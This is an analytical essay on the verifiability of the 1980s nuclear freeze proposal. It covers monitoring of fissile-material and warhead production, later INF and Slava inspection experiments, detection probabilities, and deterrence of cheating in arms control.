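Silos and missile tests are in the open, but most weapons production happens indoors. This worried supporters of the freeze as well as critics. Paul Warnke, a former SALT negotiator who wanted a freeze, told the 1982 hearings of the Federation of American Scientists that a production ban would need verification methods that nobody had yet worked out. He thought inspectors would have to visit the known factories at least once to confirm that they had been dismantled, after which satellites could perhaps watch for a restart. He was hopeful that the Soviet government would say where its main factories were, because it had already handed over data on its forces for SALT II and, in his experience, stuck to such decisions once it had made them.

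The problem Miller had raised of undeclared factories, old or new, remains. How serious it is depends on how hard the plants are to hide, and a nuclear weapon requires several very different kinds. Reactors and enrichment plants make the explosive material, workshops shape it into parts, another plant assembles the warhead, and other factories build the missile or aircraft.

### Plutonium and uranium

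Plutonium comes from reactors, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. If the fuel stays in the reactor for long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which weapon designers don't want. An operator making plutonium for bombs therefore takes the fuel out early, which is one sign a monitor can look for.

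Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, testified in March 1983 about how a halt to production could be monitored. His testimony is excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983). Reactors built to make weapons plutonium are large and give off a lot of heat, so satellites can detect whether they are running. American power reactors, and about half of the Soviet ones, had to be shut down to change fuel. To make good weapons plutonium in one of these, the operators would have had to stop and restart it roughly every two weeks. Fainberg thought satellites might be enough to detect this, and that visiting inspectors could do so easily.

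The other Soviet power reactors were harder to monitor because their operators could refuel them without shutting them down. But a reactor making weapons plutonium this way would need about 20 times its normal supply of fuel, which an inspector could hardly miss. The Soviet Union would therefore have to accept more inspection than the United States, and Fainberg expected this to be a political obstacle. Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who chaired the federation, thought the extra inspection might win over hawkish senators, because the Soviet Union could convert its civilian reactors to weapons work much more easily than the United States could, and an agreement would put inspectors at those reactors.

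Fainberg said that a country building secret reactors instead would need about as many as the whole Soviet civilian programme to change the balance of power over ten years. That seems too high, unless only a huge increase counts as a change. Adding 10 percent to an arsenal of 25,000 warheads would mean building 2,500 more. At Fainberg's rough figure of 5 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, those would take 12.5 tonnes, or 1.25 tonnes a year for ten years. Feiveson and von Hippel, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT II* (1982), put the output of the three American reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina at about 1.5 tonnes a year, and those weren't running at full capacity. So three large reactors would be enough. It is still very hard to see how anyone could hide three large, hot reactors for a decade, so Fainberg's conclusion is more convincing than his estimate.

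Reprocessing plants are easier to hide. Fainberg thought that inspectors would probably have to go inside a known plant to see whether it was working, and that a country might build and even run one without anyone noticing. This didn't trouble him much because a reprocessing plant is useless without used fuel. But power stations produce used fuel all the time. Feiveson and von Hippel listed the weapons-usable material building up in civilian nuclear industries first among four things a cutoff would have to deal with.

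Uranium production was harder to monitor. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope used in reactors and weapons. Most power reactors need about 3 percent, and weapons need far more. The same sort of enrichment plant can supply either, so Fainberg said inspectors would have to enter the known plants to make sure they made only reactor fuel.

Fainberg was less confident that secret enrichment plants would be detected if they used newer technologies. Most plants then used gaseous diffusion, and they were so big and used so much electricity that he thought nobody could build one secretly. Centrifuge plants needed only about a tenth of the space and power. He tended to think that a secret one could not run for many years undetected, but he wanted someone to study the question. Laser enrichment, which he thought might mature in five to fifteen years, would need even less space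 and would be rather difficult to find. Alton Frye, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the only answer was to strangle the technology in its cradle. Fainberg said that was impossible because many countries were working on it, and that the best remaining option was to control uranium mining.

The freeze would also have let both countries keep making highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors. Fainberg called this the most serious problem he had found, because each side would have to be sure that the other's naval fuel went to its navy. The two countries could draw the fuel from existing stocks, which could last for a very long time, or redesign the reactors to use uranium not enriched enough for bombs. With redesigned reactors, according to discussion at the hearing, a Trident submarine might need refuelling every seven years instead of every nine, and Fainberg thought the US Navy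 would find that rather onerous.

Supporters relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to monitor all the civilian plants. It already inspected nuclear industries around the world using seals, sensors and periodic visits. The National Academies noted that the Soviet Union had recently volunteered some of its civilian plants for IAEA inspection. Von Hippel conceded that IAEA methods couldn't rule out the secret production of one or a few warheads, but claimed they would catch cheating large enough to matter beside tens of thousands of existing weapons.

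### The plutonium already in stock

A cutoff would stop the production of new material but would not show how much a country already had, and the experts knew little about existing stocks. In 1982 Carl Duckett, a former CIA official, pressed Forsberg on whether "production" meant components or final assembly. He added that establishing the initial inventory might be one of the most critical problems, because to his knowledge nobody clearly understood how much material was on hand. A table printed with the 1983 hearing listed 80 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium for the United States but had question marks for the Soviet stock and production rate.

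It is easy to work out what such ignorance might hide. If S is the estimated stock, e is the fraction by which the true stock exceeds it, and m is the plutonium in one warhead, then the number of warheads that the unrecorded plutonium could supply is

N = e × S / m

The table below uses the American 80 tonnes as a stand-in for the unknown Soviet figure, and Fainberg's 5 kilograms per warhead.

| Error in the stock estimate | Unrecorded plutonium | Possible warheads | Share of an arsenal of 20,000 to 30,000 |
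|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.8 tonnes | 160 | 0.5 to 0.8 percent |
| 5 percent | 4 tonnes | 800 | 3 to 4 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 tonnes | 1,600 | 5 to 8 percent |
| 20 percent | 16 tonnes | 3,200 | 11 to 16 percent |
| 30 percent | 24 tonnes | 4,800 | 16 to 24 percent |

The lower rows are the realistic ones for the early 1980s. Fainberg said that even measuring the 80 tonnes to within 20 or 30 percent would take a long time and expose many people to a lot of radiation. An inspection that accurate could still miss enough plutonium for several thousand warheads. That would be a large arsenal for any other country, but a modest fraction of what each superpower had.

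Plutonium, recorded or not, is a danger under a freeze only if somebody can make it into warheads without being caught. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, asked von Hippel whether the Soviet Union could get 10 percent more warheads by taking old bombs apart and using the material more efficiently. Von Hippel said yes. That would add 2,000 to 3,000 warheads, as many as an error of 12 to 19 percent in the plutonium estimate would allow. The Soviet Union wouldn't have to hide any plutonium or restart a reactor. William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment added that the United States had no way to verify such a change, and von Hippel agreed.

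The United States had shown how loose this limit was. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, and by 1971 it had shut down ten of its fourteen plutonium reactors. According to Feiveson and von Hippel, it still built about a thousand new warheads a year, largely by recycling material from retired ones. Von Hippel supported a cutoff for its long-term effect. He pointed out that President Eisenhower had first proposed one in 1956, when the stocks were about a tenth as large, and argued that the superpowers could not have gone as far with multiple warheads if they had agreed to it then.

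Fainberg suggested that each side put its stocks under regular inspection or, better, hand over a large part of them every year to an international store. Eventually they could bury the material or burn it in reactors. This would have made the limit much tighter, but it goes well beyond a freeze.

### Making the warheads

Since a cutoff left so much material available, a freeze on warhead numbers depended on a ban on making warheads. Warhead manufacture was the hardest part of the production chain to monitor. The plutonium for 100 warheads weighs about half a tonne and takes up only about 30 litres. A workshop for shaping it needs skilled people and special equipment, but no large, visible features such as a cooling tower or a railway siding.

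The model freeze that Paine and Karas drew up for the Federation of American Scientists in 1982 would have closed the known warhead plants. In the United States these were the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made uranium and lithium parts for the second stage of thermonuclear weapons; Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made the fission stage; and Pantex in Texas, which assembled the warheads. Paine and Karas wrote only that American intelligence had "no doubt" identified similar plants on the Soviet side. Satellites could show whether a known plant had stopped work. Paine and Karas argued that a country would need at least two or three years to copy its warhead plants in secret, so a ban would be safe from unknown plants for about that long. In the meantime the two governments would negotiate to put all their nuclear plants and stocks under IAEA safeguards.

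This claim is more cautious than it first appears, because it means the warhead ban was verifiable for only the first few years unless the Soviet Union opened its entire nuclear complex to inspectors. Paine and Karas also gave no evidence for their estimate of two or three years. The estimate is plausible for copying a whole industry, but a country that wanted a few hundred extra warheads wouldn't need to do that.

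Maintenance complicated monitoring. Warheads need repairs, so Paine's 1983 treaty outline replaced the closed plants with a single maintenance facility. People there would still take warheads apart and put them back together, so inspectors would have to count what went in and what came out. Paine listed ten ways to monitor a treaty, from sensors outside the country to inspectors stationed there permanently. One was for ordinary citizens to report violations they had seen or heard of, which might well have been more useful than satellites for finding a hidden workshop.

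Few experts outside the freeze campaign were satisfied that a halt to production could be monitored. The Reagan administration said that even very intrusive inspection would give very low confidence in a ban on making warheads, and the National Academies found that some defenders of SALT shared this concern. A British defence minister told Parliament that the production of smaller nuclear weapons was among the things that could be "extremely difficult to verify" (Hansard, 1983). Steven Baker, an arms-control specialist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Observer in May 1982 that without on-site inspection a secret stockpile of warheads could be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through".

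Supporters answered that a warhead is usable only if somebody also builds support equipment, trains crews, guards the weapons and sets up a chain of command, and that each of these is another chance for discovery. This is a good argument about a new missile force, but a much weaker one about extra bombs that an existing air force already knows how to guard and drop.

### Missiles, bombers and dual-capable aircraft

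Production of large missiles was much easier to monitor. The heads of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in July 1981 that the Soviet Union had 134 major final assembly plants for weapons, supported by more than 3,500 other installations, and that 49 plants made missile equipment. They also gave yearly production figures for each type of missile. Paine and Karas took this as evidence that the United States could verify the closure of the main missile plants, since nothing would be going in or out of a closed plant and satellites would detect any sustained change.

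They would have closed the assembly plants but let other factories go on making missile components, because existing missiles needed spares. In its introduction to their plan, the federation asked what the "real meaning" of this decision was but did not answer. It's a fair question, because a country with a large stock of spare parts has much of what it needs to assemble new missiles. In the 1983 version, Paine proposed to ban the production of missile stages as well. That would shrink the stock of parts, but inspectors would have to watch more factories, and worn-out stages would be harder to replace.

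Paine and Karas thought that bomber plants could close too if both countries gave up developing new conventional bombers and agreed on what a long-range bomber was. SALT II had shown how difficult it was to agree on a definition. To tell bombers from reconnaissance versions of the same aircraft, the negotiators had settled on "functionally related observable differences", meaning features that a satellite could see and that affected what the aircraft could do. The lack of a bomb bay would qualify, for example, because an aircraft without one can't do a bomber's job.

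This rule couldn't settle the argument over whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber. Everyone agreed that it was a bomber, but whether it was a heavy one depended on how far it could fly with a given load and what missions it would be sent on, which a photograph can't show. Critics told the National Academies that a freeze would raise many more of these questions, since negotiators would have to make similar judgements about every fighter-bomber with a possible nuclear role. Hyland complained in 1983 that freeze supporters hardly ever mentioned the F-15 and F-16, two of the main American fighters.

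With fighters there may be nothing to observe, because the same F-16 can carry nuclear or conventional bombs. Supporters of the freeze suggested building observable differences into tactical aircraft, as had been done for bombers, but a country that wanted flexible aircraft would have little reason to agree. Paine and Karas conceded that a halt to replacing and modernising dual-capable weapons did "not seem politically feasible for the immediate future", because their production was so closely tied to that of conventional weapons. They proposed to freeze the number of each type and the nuclear payload assigned to it. Each side could still replace old aircraft with better ones, and could move existing warheads between types at agreed exchange rates. For example, it might retire a squadron of carrier aircraft and put warheads with the same total payload on submarine-launched cruise missiles.

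Paine's 1983 outline added a promise not to get around the treaty by giving conventional units a nuclear role. The promise covered strike aircraft, howitzers and ships with short-range missiles, and inspectors would check some of the ships with portable detectors. But giving a unit a nuclear role is largely a matter of training, equipment and access to bombs. Each of these schemes therefore depended on knowing the number and location of warheads, which monitors were worst at finding out.

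### Is a complete ban easier to check?

The campaign's general reply to these objections was Forsberg's claim that a complete ban is easier to verify than a partial one. The claim contains two arguments, and one is much better than the other.

The better argument is that a complete ban is easier to monitor than a partial one. If a treaty allows a factory to make 50 missiles a year, monitors have to count them, and if it allows one model and bans another, they have to tell the models apart. If the factory must make nothing, a single loaded railcar is evidence of a violation. The argument also applies to whole industries. Pantex and its Soviet counterpart could close under a complete freeze. Under a freeze on strategic weapons alone, they would go on assembling warheads for artillery and short-range missiles, and an inspector would have to look inside the boxes to tell these from strategic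 warheads.

The other argument is about probability. Someone who wants to deploy a secret weapon has to take several steps, and monitors have a chance to catch each one. If the chances of detection are p₁, p₂ and so on, and they are independent, the chance of getting away with every step is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Fainberg gave the example of a 95 percent chance of catching illegal deployment and the same chance of catching illegal production of material. A cheater would then have a 1 in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) of escaping detection on both.

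This only works if the cheater has to take all the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have a 90 percent chance of noticing secret plutonium production, a 20 percent chance of noticing warhead assembly, and a 60 percent chance of noticing missile production. A country that needs all three steps has a 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 3 percent, chance of escaping notice. A country that uses old plutonium and puts the new bombs on aircraft it already has needs only the second step, and has an 80 percent chance of escaping notice. The chances of detection may not be independent either. A government that is good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding another, and in the worst case Fainberg's two checks together would be no better than one.

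Paine made a more careful version of the argument in 1983. A limit on deployment alone would let each side keep improving its missiles, so he would add a ban on tests. Each side could still stockpile weapons for a breakout, so he would also ban production. He argued that the Soviet Union could build weapons secretly with or without a treaty, but a production ban would at least give the United States grounds to ask questions and more chances to catch violations of the other bans. In return, he would settle for moderate confidence in some parts of the treaty. This argument seems right, and it makes the production ban a useful addition to bans that monitors can check well, but it doesn't show that they can check the production ban itself.

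Warnke accepted the general argument "to some extent". He thought it held for bans on nuclear explosions and flight tests, but he could not say without reservation that "the more comprehensive the treaty is, the easier verification becomes", because there was no established way to verify a production ban. One of his questioners argued that the more activities a treaty covers, the more often monitors will see some small sign of cheating, and the harder it becomes to decide when to declare a violation.

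The freeze also had exceptions. Depending on the version, it allowed naval reactor fuel, tritium, spare parts, warhead repairs, replacement submarines and most dual-capable aircraft. Hyland went through Paine's list of exceptions and asked why he still called it a freeze. Paine replied that it would stop every current American programme except the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. That is true, and most of the exceptions were sensible, but each one meant that monitors would again have to count items and tell permitted ones from banned ones.

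### What later inspections showed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, five years after these hearings began, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty, American inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, watched what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

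Votkinsk was difficult to monitor, according to a history of the inspections published online by the Federation of American Scientists. The plant had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile was in its railcar. Soviet officials objected to how it would operate. The two sides had signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures in December 1989, but they had to agree on further technical changes before the machine went into service at the end of March 1990.

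The case gives some support to both sides of the 1982 argument. Freeze supporters had said that partial bans force inspectors to tell similar things apart, and the United States needed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, and a good deal of diplomacy to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25. Nobody would have needed CargoScan if the plant had closed. Miller wrote in 1982 that neither superpower had been willing to accept intrusive inspection. That was true then, but it changed sooner than most critics expected. Miller's main objection about production still stood, because an inspector at the gate of a known factory cannot find an unknown one.

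The treaty also did not cover the warheads. Von Hippel and colleagues recall an administration official saying at the 1988 ratification hearings that verifying their destruction would be too intrusive. The two governments let inspectors live next to a missile factory but weren't ready to let them near a warhead.

American negotiators refused to limit sea-launched cruise missiles, arguing that nobody could tell nuclear ones from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had helped set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan, arranged for a group of scientists to test this claim. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy lent them the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers.

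*The Black Sea Experiment*, by Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, describes the Soviet method, in which a helicopter carried a neutron detector past the ship. Weapons plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and give off neutrons. The detector picked up these neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. The Soviet physicists later revealed that their side had already flown the system over American ships.

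The Americans used a germanium detector, which identifies isotopes by measuring the energies of the gamma rays they emit. They left it on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, for 20 minutes. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, reported that the detector found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and could probably have identified them from 4 metres. The measurements did not reveal detailed information about the warhead's design, although the US Energy Department had worried that such inspections would give away secrets.

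It was an easy target, however, because the launcher stood above the deck and had no shielding. Critics in the US Navy pointed out that a crew could shield its warheads, keep them below deck or leave them ashore. The figure of tens of metres in *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) is also for unshielded weapons. The paper suggested X-raying missile canisters, because the X-rays would show either a warhead's dense core or the shielding that hid it. Inspectors could also fire neutrons at an object and look for the radiation released when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) calls this active method more reliable, and describes how customs officers screened a suspicious shipping container with ordinary equipment and missed the uranium inside.

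None of these methods works beyond some tens of metres. They would have helped with the dual-capable problem by showing whether a particular missile on a ship was nuclear, but they would not have helped find a secret warhead workshop in a country the size of the Soviet Union.

The plutonium part of the freeze eventually came about. Just after the *Slava* experiment, Velikhov took an American delegation to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals, to show that the Soviet Union had begun to shut down its plutonium reactors. The United States had already shut down its own on safety grounds after the Chernobyl accident. In 1994 the two countries agreed to end plutonium production for weapons. The agreement shows that such a ban was negotiable, but by then neither government wanted more plutonium. In 1982 the Energy Department was planning to almost triple its plutonium output, so a ban would have been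 much harder to negotiate then.

Duckett's question about existing stocks was harder to answer. When Congress ordered a study of how to verify the dismantling of warheads, the Energy Department questioned whether counting dismantled warheads was much use while nobody was sure how many warheads the Soviet Union had. It didn't dispute the method that von Hippel, the Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev and their colleagues had proposed.

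Steve Fetter, one of the physicists on the *Slava*, found a way to reduce that uncertainty. All Soviet plutonium and most American plutonium came from reactors with graphite cores. While a reactor runs, neutrons slowly change trace elements in the graphite into different isotopes. By measuring the isotopes in a sample, scientists can estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's lifetime, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made. Inspectors could then compare this estimate with the government's declaration. Based on the figures in the table above, each percentage point they cut from the error would account for another 160 possible warheads. A US government laboratory tested the technique and found it accurate, but no arms-control agreement has used it yet.

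## How much certainty about compliance is enough?

American officials described anything below a 50 percent chance of detection as "low confidence". But Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that a Soviet planner tempted to cheat would probably see a somewhat less than even chance of being caught as a "prohibitively high risk", especially after considering how the United States might react. The Federation of American Scientists quoted him in September 1982 to argue that not every part of a freeze needed high-confidence monitoring.

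Both judgements can be correct. The planner cares about the risk of getting caught, while a senator deciding whether to trust the agreement wants to know whether the Soviet Union is already cheating. If monitors would miss most cheating, a failure to find any is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose the senator initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Soviet Union is cheating. If monitors with a 40 percent chance of catching it find nothing, that estimate should fall only to about 6 percent. If they had a 94 percent chance of catching it, the estimate should fall below 1 percent. Monitoring may therefore be good enough to deter the planner but not to reassure the senator. This is one reason experts who agreed about what satellites could see still disagreed about whether a freeze was verifiable.

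### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Supporters of SALT asked for "adequate" verification. In *SALT II: Verification*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University, Milburn and Watman (1979) defined this as verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. "Timely" meant early enough for the United States to protect itself, and "significant" meant large enough to matter strategically. They conceded, as a cautious estimate, that the Soviet Union might manage to deploy 100 extra ICBMs of an existing type in secret, but they still thought SALT II passed the test. They also didn't require proof that would stand up in court. The United States could raise a suspicion with the Soviet government and treat an evasive answer as evidence.

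The Reagan administration raised the standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, which in practice meant more emphasis on on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter standard. Violations can add up even if each is too small to matter. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) had warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance. Jeffrey Barlow, the Heritage Foundation analyst who attacked the freeze in 1982, added that a government that wants to stay in an agreement tends to persuade itself that the other side is complying. His example was the SALT complaints commission, which Duckett, the former CIA official, had praised. American representatives raised probable violations there, the Soviet representatives told them they were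 wrong, and the Americans eventually dropped the matter. It is hard to tell from outside whether an American who accepted a Soviet explanation had learned new facts or had just stopped pressing the complaint.

The main argument against a stricter standard is that somebody who doesn't want an agreement can always ask for more certainty. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute where Forsberg had worked, observed that it was never clear how much of the two governments' worry about verification was genuine and how much was a convenient way to avoid limits. Either way, the standard had practical effects. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in June 1982 that verification had become a key influence on what treaties limited, and that the Senate's debate on SALT II showed how much Senate approval depended on it. But the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspectors in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range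 missiles, so the demand for them was not only an obstacle.

### The cheater's calculation

Brown's argument can be written as a simple choice. Let G be what a government expects to gain by cheating, p the chance of detection, and C the cost of getting caught. Cheating pays only if

G > p × C

Nobody can measure the gain from cheating (G) or the loss from getting caught (C), but we need only the ratio between them. If the chance of getting caught (p) is 40 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the loss is less than 2.5 times the gain. Brown's claim therefore depends on how bad getting caught would be.

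The Federation of American Scientists thought the Soviet Union would do itself more harm by secretly cheating than by openly withdrawing. It expected that if the United States discovered the cheating, it would resume the arms race with special force and refuse new agreements with Moscow for a long time. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had called the fear of making the other side angry "type III deterrence". The federation also argued that Soviet planners did not know everything American monitors could do, and that a defector or an accident might expose even a well-hidden project.

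Supporters then combined the chances of detecting a violation at different stages and over several years. Milburn and Watman divided the work on a new weapon into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and thought the United States had at least a fair chance of noticing each stage except research. Even if that chance were only 50 percent at each of the other four stages, a secret programme would escape detection only about 6 percent of the time. Detection also becomes more likely the longer a programme runs. A 10 percent chance each year adds up to 41 percent over five years and 65 percent over ten, and Milburn and Watman thought a major weapons programme took at least ten.

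These figures, like Fainberg's calculation for production, assume that the checks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 30 percent chance that the Soviet Union has found a way to defeat all four checks at once, perhaps by learning exactly what American satellites can see. The chance of missing the programme then rises from 6 percent to 34 percent.

The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to a response. If r is the chance that it does, the condition becomes G > p × r × C. The table uses invented but plausible numbers. Its last column shows how many times larger than the gain the penalty must be to deter cheating.

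| Case | Chance of detection | Chance of a response | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "low confidence" check | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Four independent checks of 50% each | 94% | 100% | 1.1 |
| The same, with a 30% chance that one deception defeats them all | 66% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Four checks that succeed or fail together | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Four independent checks and a doubtful response | 94% | 20% | 5.3 |
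| Certain detection and a doubtful response | 100% | 20% | 5.0 |

Brown's argument holds up fairly well even if all four checks succeed or fail together, because the chance of detection is still 50 percent, above the level he thought would deter a Soviet planner. Doubt about whether a detected violation would be punished weakens the argument much more. If the Soviet government expects punishment for only one in five detected violations, certain detection deters it less than a 40 percent chance of detection with certain punishment.

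### Do a few hundred warheads matter?

Freeze supporters thought the gain from cheating was close to zero. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the explosive equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and each side could deliver that much even after a surprise attack. A few hidden warheads would not change this. Barlow's own count put the US force at 2,107 equivalent megatons, so the United States could lose four-fifths of it and still have 400. The physicist Richard Garwin doubted that a comprehensive freeze was feasible, but he told the Federation's hearings in September 1982 that once a country has enough warheads, having two or three times as many "does not seem to make any difference".

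The 100 secret ICBMs that Milburn and Watman were prepared to overlook would carry 1,000 warheads if all were the largest Soviet type, which SALT II limited to ten warheads each. That would add about 13 percent to Barlow's total of 7,500 Soviet strategic warheads, but it would not help the Soviet Union find American submarines.

In his Heritage Foundation paper, Barlow answered that the number of warheads a country needs depends on their purpose. The United States planned to fire its missiles only after absorbing a first strike, in which it could expect to lose most of its ICBMs, a majority of its bombers and almost half of its missile submarines. The surviving weapons would have to deter an attack and, if that failed, destroy Soviet military forces as well as threaten cities. These losses would shrink the margin considerably, but Barlow didn't show that fewer than 400 equivalent megatons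 would survive. His argument is stronger when applied to destroying military forces, because a country that wants to fight that kind of nuclear war can always find a use for more warheads.

US senators disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying with SALT II's ban on rapidly reloading missile silos. In 1980 the United States had observed Soviet crews practising reloading during war games. The reloading took a few days, but the two sides had never agreed on what "rapid" meant. Senator James McClure, a Republican, said that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty and had stockpiled at least 1,000 to 2,000 spare missiles. Senator Joseph Biden, a Democrat, saw no real sign that it could reload rapidly.

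Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, thought both of them were missing the point. He argued in a 1983 article that the American approach to arms control assumed each side had about as many missiles as launchers, while the Soviet Union was planning for what came after the first exchange. He complained that a CIA official who briefed senators about the Soviet reload missiles had been untroubled by them, because the official expected that nobody would be able to fire anything after that exchange. William Clark, the national security adviser, recommended the article to Reagan, and a copy is in *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), a file of White House staff papers. Everyone in this dispute was using the same intelligence, but they disagreed about whether a nuclear war would continue after the first exchange, which satellites could not settle.

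Critics also worried about the political effects of a perceived Soviet lead. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator and a leading opponent of SALT II, believed in the late 1970s that the Soviet Union was using its perceived power to take risks and gain influence, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. On this view, a lead can be useful even if nobody could exploit it in a war. The Federation of American Scientists agreed in part, describing the risks of Soviet cheating as political in the first instance because they involved each side's perception of who was moving ahead. *Freeze verification*, a January 1983 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also called the risks largely political and argued that they were smaller than the risks of continuing to build weapons.

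But to get political advantage from secret warheads, the Soviet government would have to reveal them, and so reveal that it had cheated. The political argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about breakout, when it would no longer be hiding the warheads.

Freeze supporters said that extra warheads were nearly worthless, but also that fear of a renewed American build-up would deter the Soviet Union from cheating. If extra warheads are nearly worthless, it isn't obvious why thousands of new American ones would frighten Soviet leaders. The best answer is probably that a full arms race would hurt the Soviet Union economically and politically as well as militarily, so hiding a few hundred weapons wouldn't be worth the risk of starting one. That is plausible, but it still requires Soviet leaders to care more about American warheads than freeze supporters thought was justified.

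### Breakout and the open society

At the 1982 hearings, Duckett worried about breakout, specifically that a guidance system proven on space launches could go into production within months. He told Forsberg that this was "a true existing problem" but no reason to stop thinking about a freeze. Forsberg replied that she knew of no advance in weapons technology that would significantly alter the nuclear or overall military balance.

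Forsberg was asking how much a new weapon could change the balance, while Duckett was asking how quickly one could appear. Forsberg's answer is good if the balance is as insensitive to new weapons as she thought, but it is much less reassuring to someone who believes, as many critics did, that more accurate missiles would endanger American silos.

The speed of the American response to a violation matters too. Paine and Karas, who designed the model freeze for the Federation of American Scientists, would have put the warhead plants into caretaker status instead of demolishing them. The United States could then have restarted production sooner if the Soviet Union broke out of the freeze, but the Soviet Union could have restarted sooner too. Dismantling the plants on both sides would have slowed both a breakout and the response to it, and would have favoured whichever side had kept a secret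 plant.

The cheater's calculation is also hard to apply to breakout, because a government may be able to prepare for breakout legally. Wallop gave the example of a Soviet missile-defence system with transportable radars and interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, part of the 1972 SALT agreements, did not limit how many of these components a country could produce and store. If the Soviet government renounced the treaty and then deployed them, the United States would have no legal complaint. A better chance of detection would give warning of these steps but would not deter them, because they would not be violations.

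Hardliners added that an agreement would weaken an open society more than a closed one. *Freeze verification* summarised their case: the Soviet Union could hide its violations more easily, and a democracy would relax its efforts while the Soviet Union continued its own. The article replied that monitoring and warning arrangements could be good enough, and that a freeze would gradually make the Soviet Union less confident that it could fight a nuclear war.

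A questioner at the Federation of American Scientists hearings worried that American weapons scientists would go off and make better television sets, while Soviet ones sat in a laboratory somewhere in Smolensk, ready to resume work at once. Garwin, who had worked part-time at an American weapons laboratory for many years, didn't believe it. He said related work, including fusion research, offered enough interesting problems to keep American scientists busy. If the Soviet Union tested something new, the United States would get to work as soon as it saw the test. His argument is convincing about scientists, but it doesn't answer the fear that Congress and the public would lose interest in paying for a response.

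### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem long before the freeze. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960), a RAND Corporation study, he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a government unless it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He put the point as a question in the title of a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?"

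*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé's article divided military responses into two kinds. "Restorative" measures return the injured side to where it would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought a cheater could reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even," so restorative measures would deter very little.

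The formula gives the same result. If the response only takes away what the cheater gained, then C equals G, and cheating is worthwhile whenever p is less than 1. At a 40 percent chance of detection, the injured country would have to take away the gain and add a penalty 1.5 times as large. Iklé warned that to do this, the injured country would have to make two sacrifices, spending more on its military and accepting a greater risk of competition. He was also sceptical about world opinion, partly because people forgot so quickly.

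Wallop used Iklé's article to explain why democracies avoid that sacrifice. Unless the violator confesses, politicians fear that their evidence won't convince the public. A leader who announces a violation then has to propose something expensive to make up for it, and may also have to admit that a treaty he supported has failed. While talks continue, it never seems a good time to accuse the other side, and allies give each other reasons to wait.

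The Versailles Treaty, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, supports some of this. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study of four known cases of cheating, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) describe how the Allies threatened in 1920 to occupy German territory and quickly obtained most of what they asked for. By the middle of the decade, Britain and France were tired of enforcement. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the violations in a speech to the Reichstag. The Allies had long known about nearly all of them, and still disbanded their inspection commissions a month later. Germany was a democracy then, so the case also shows that closed societies are not the only ones that cheat.

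The study includes only countries that cheated, so it cannot show how often the fear of detection deters cheating. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some might call their sample skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are rare.

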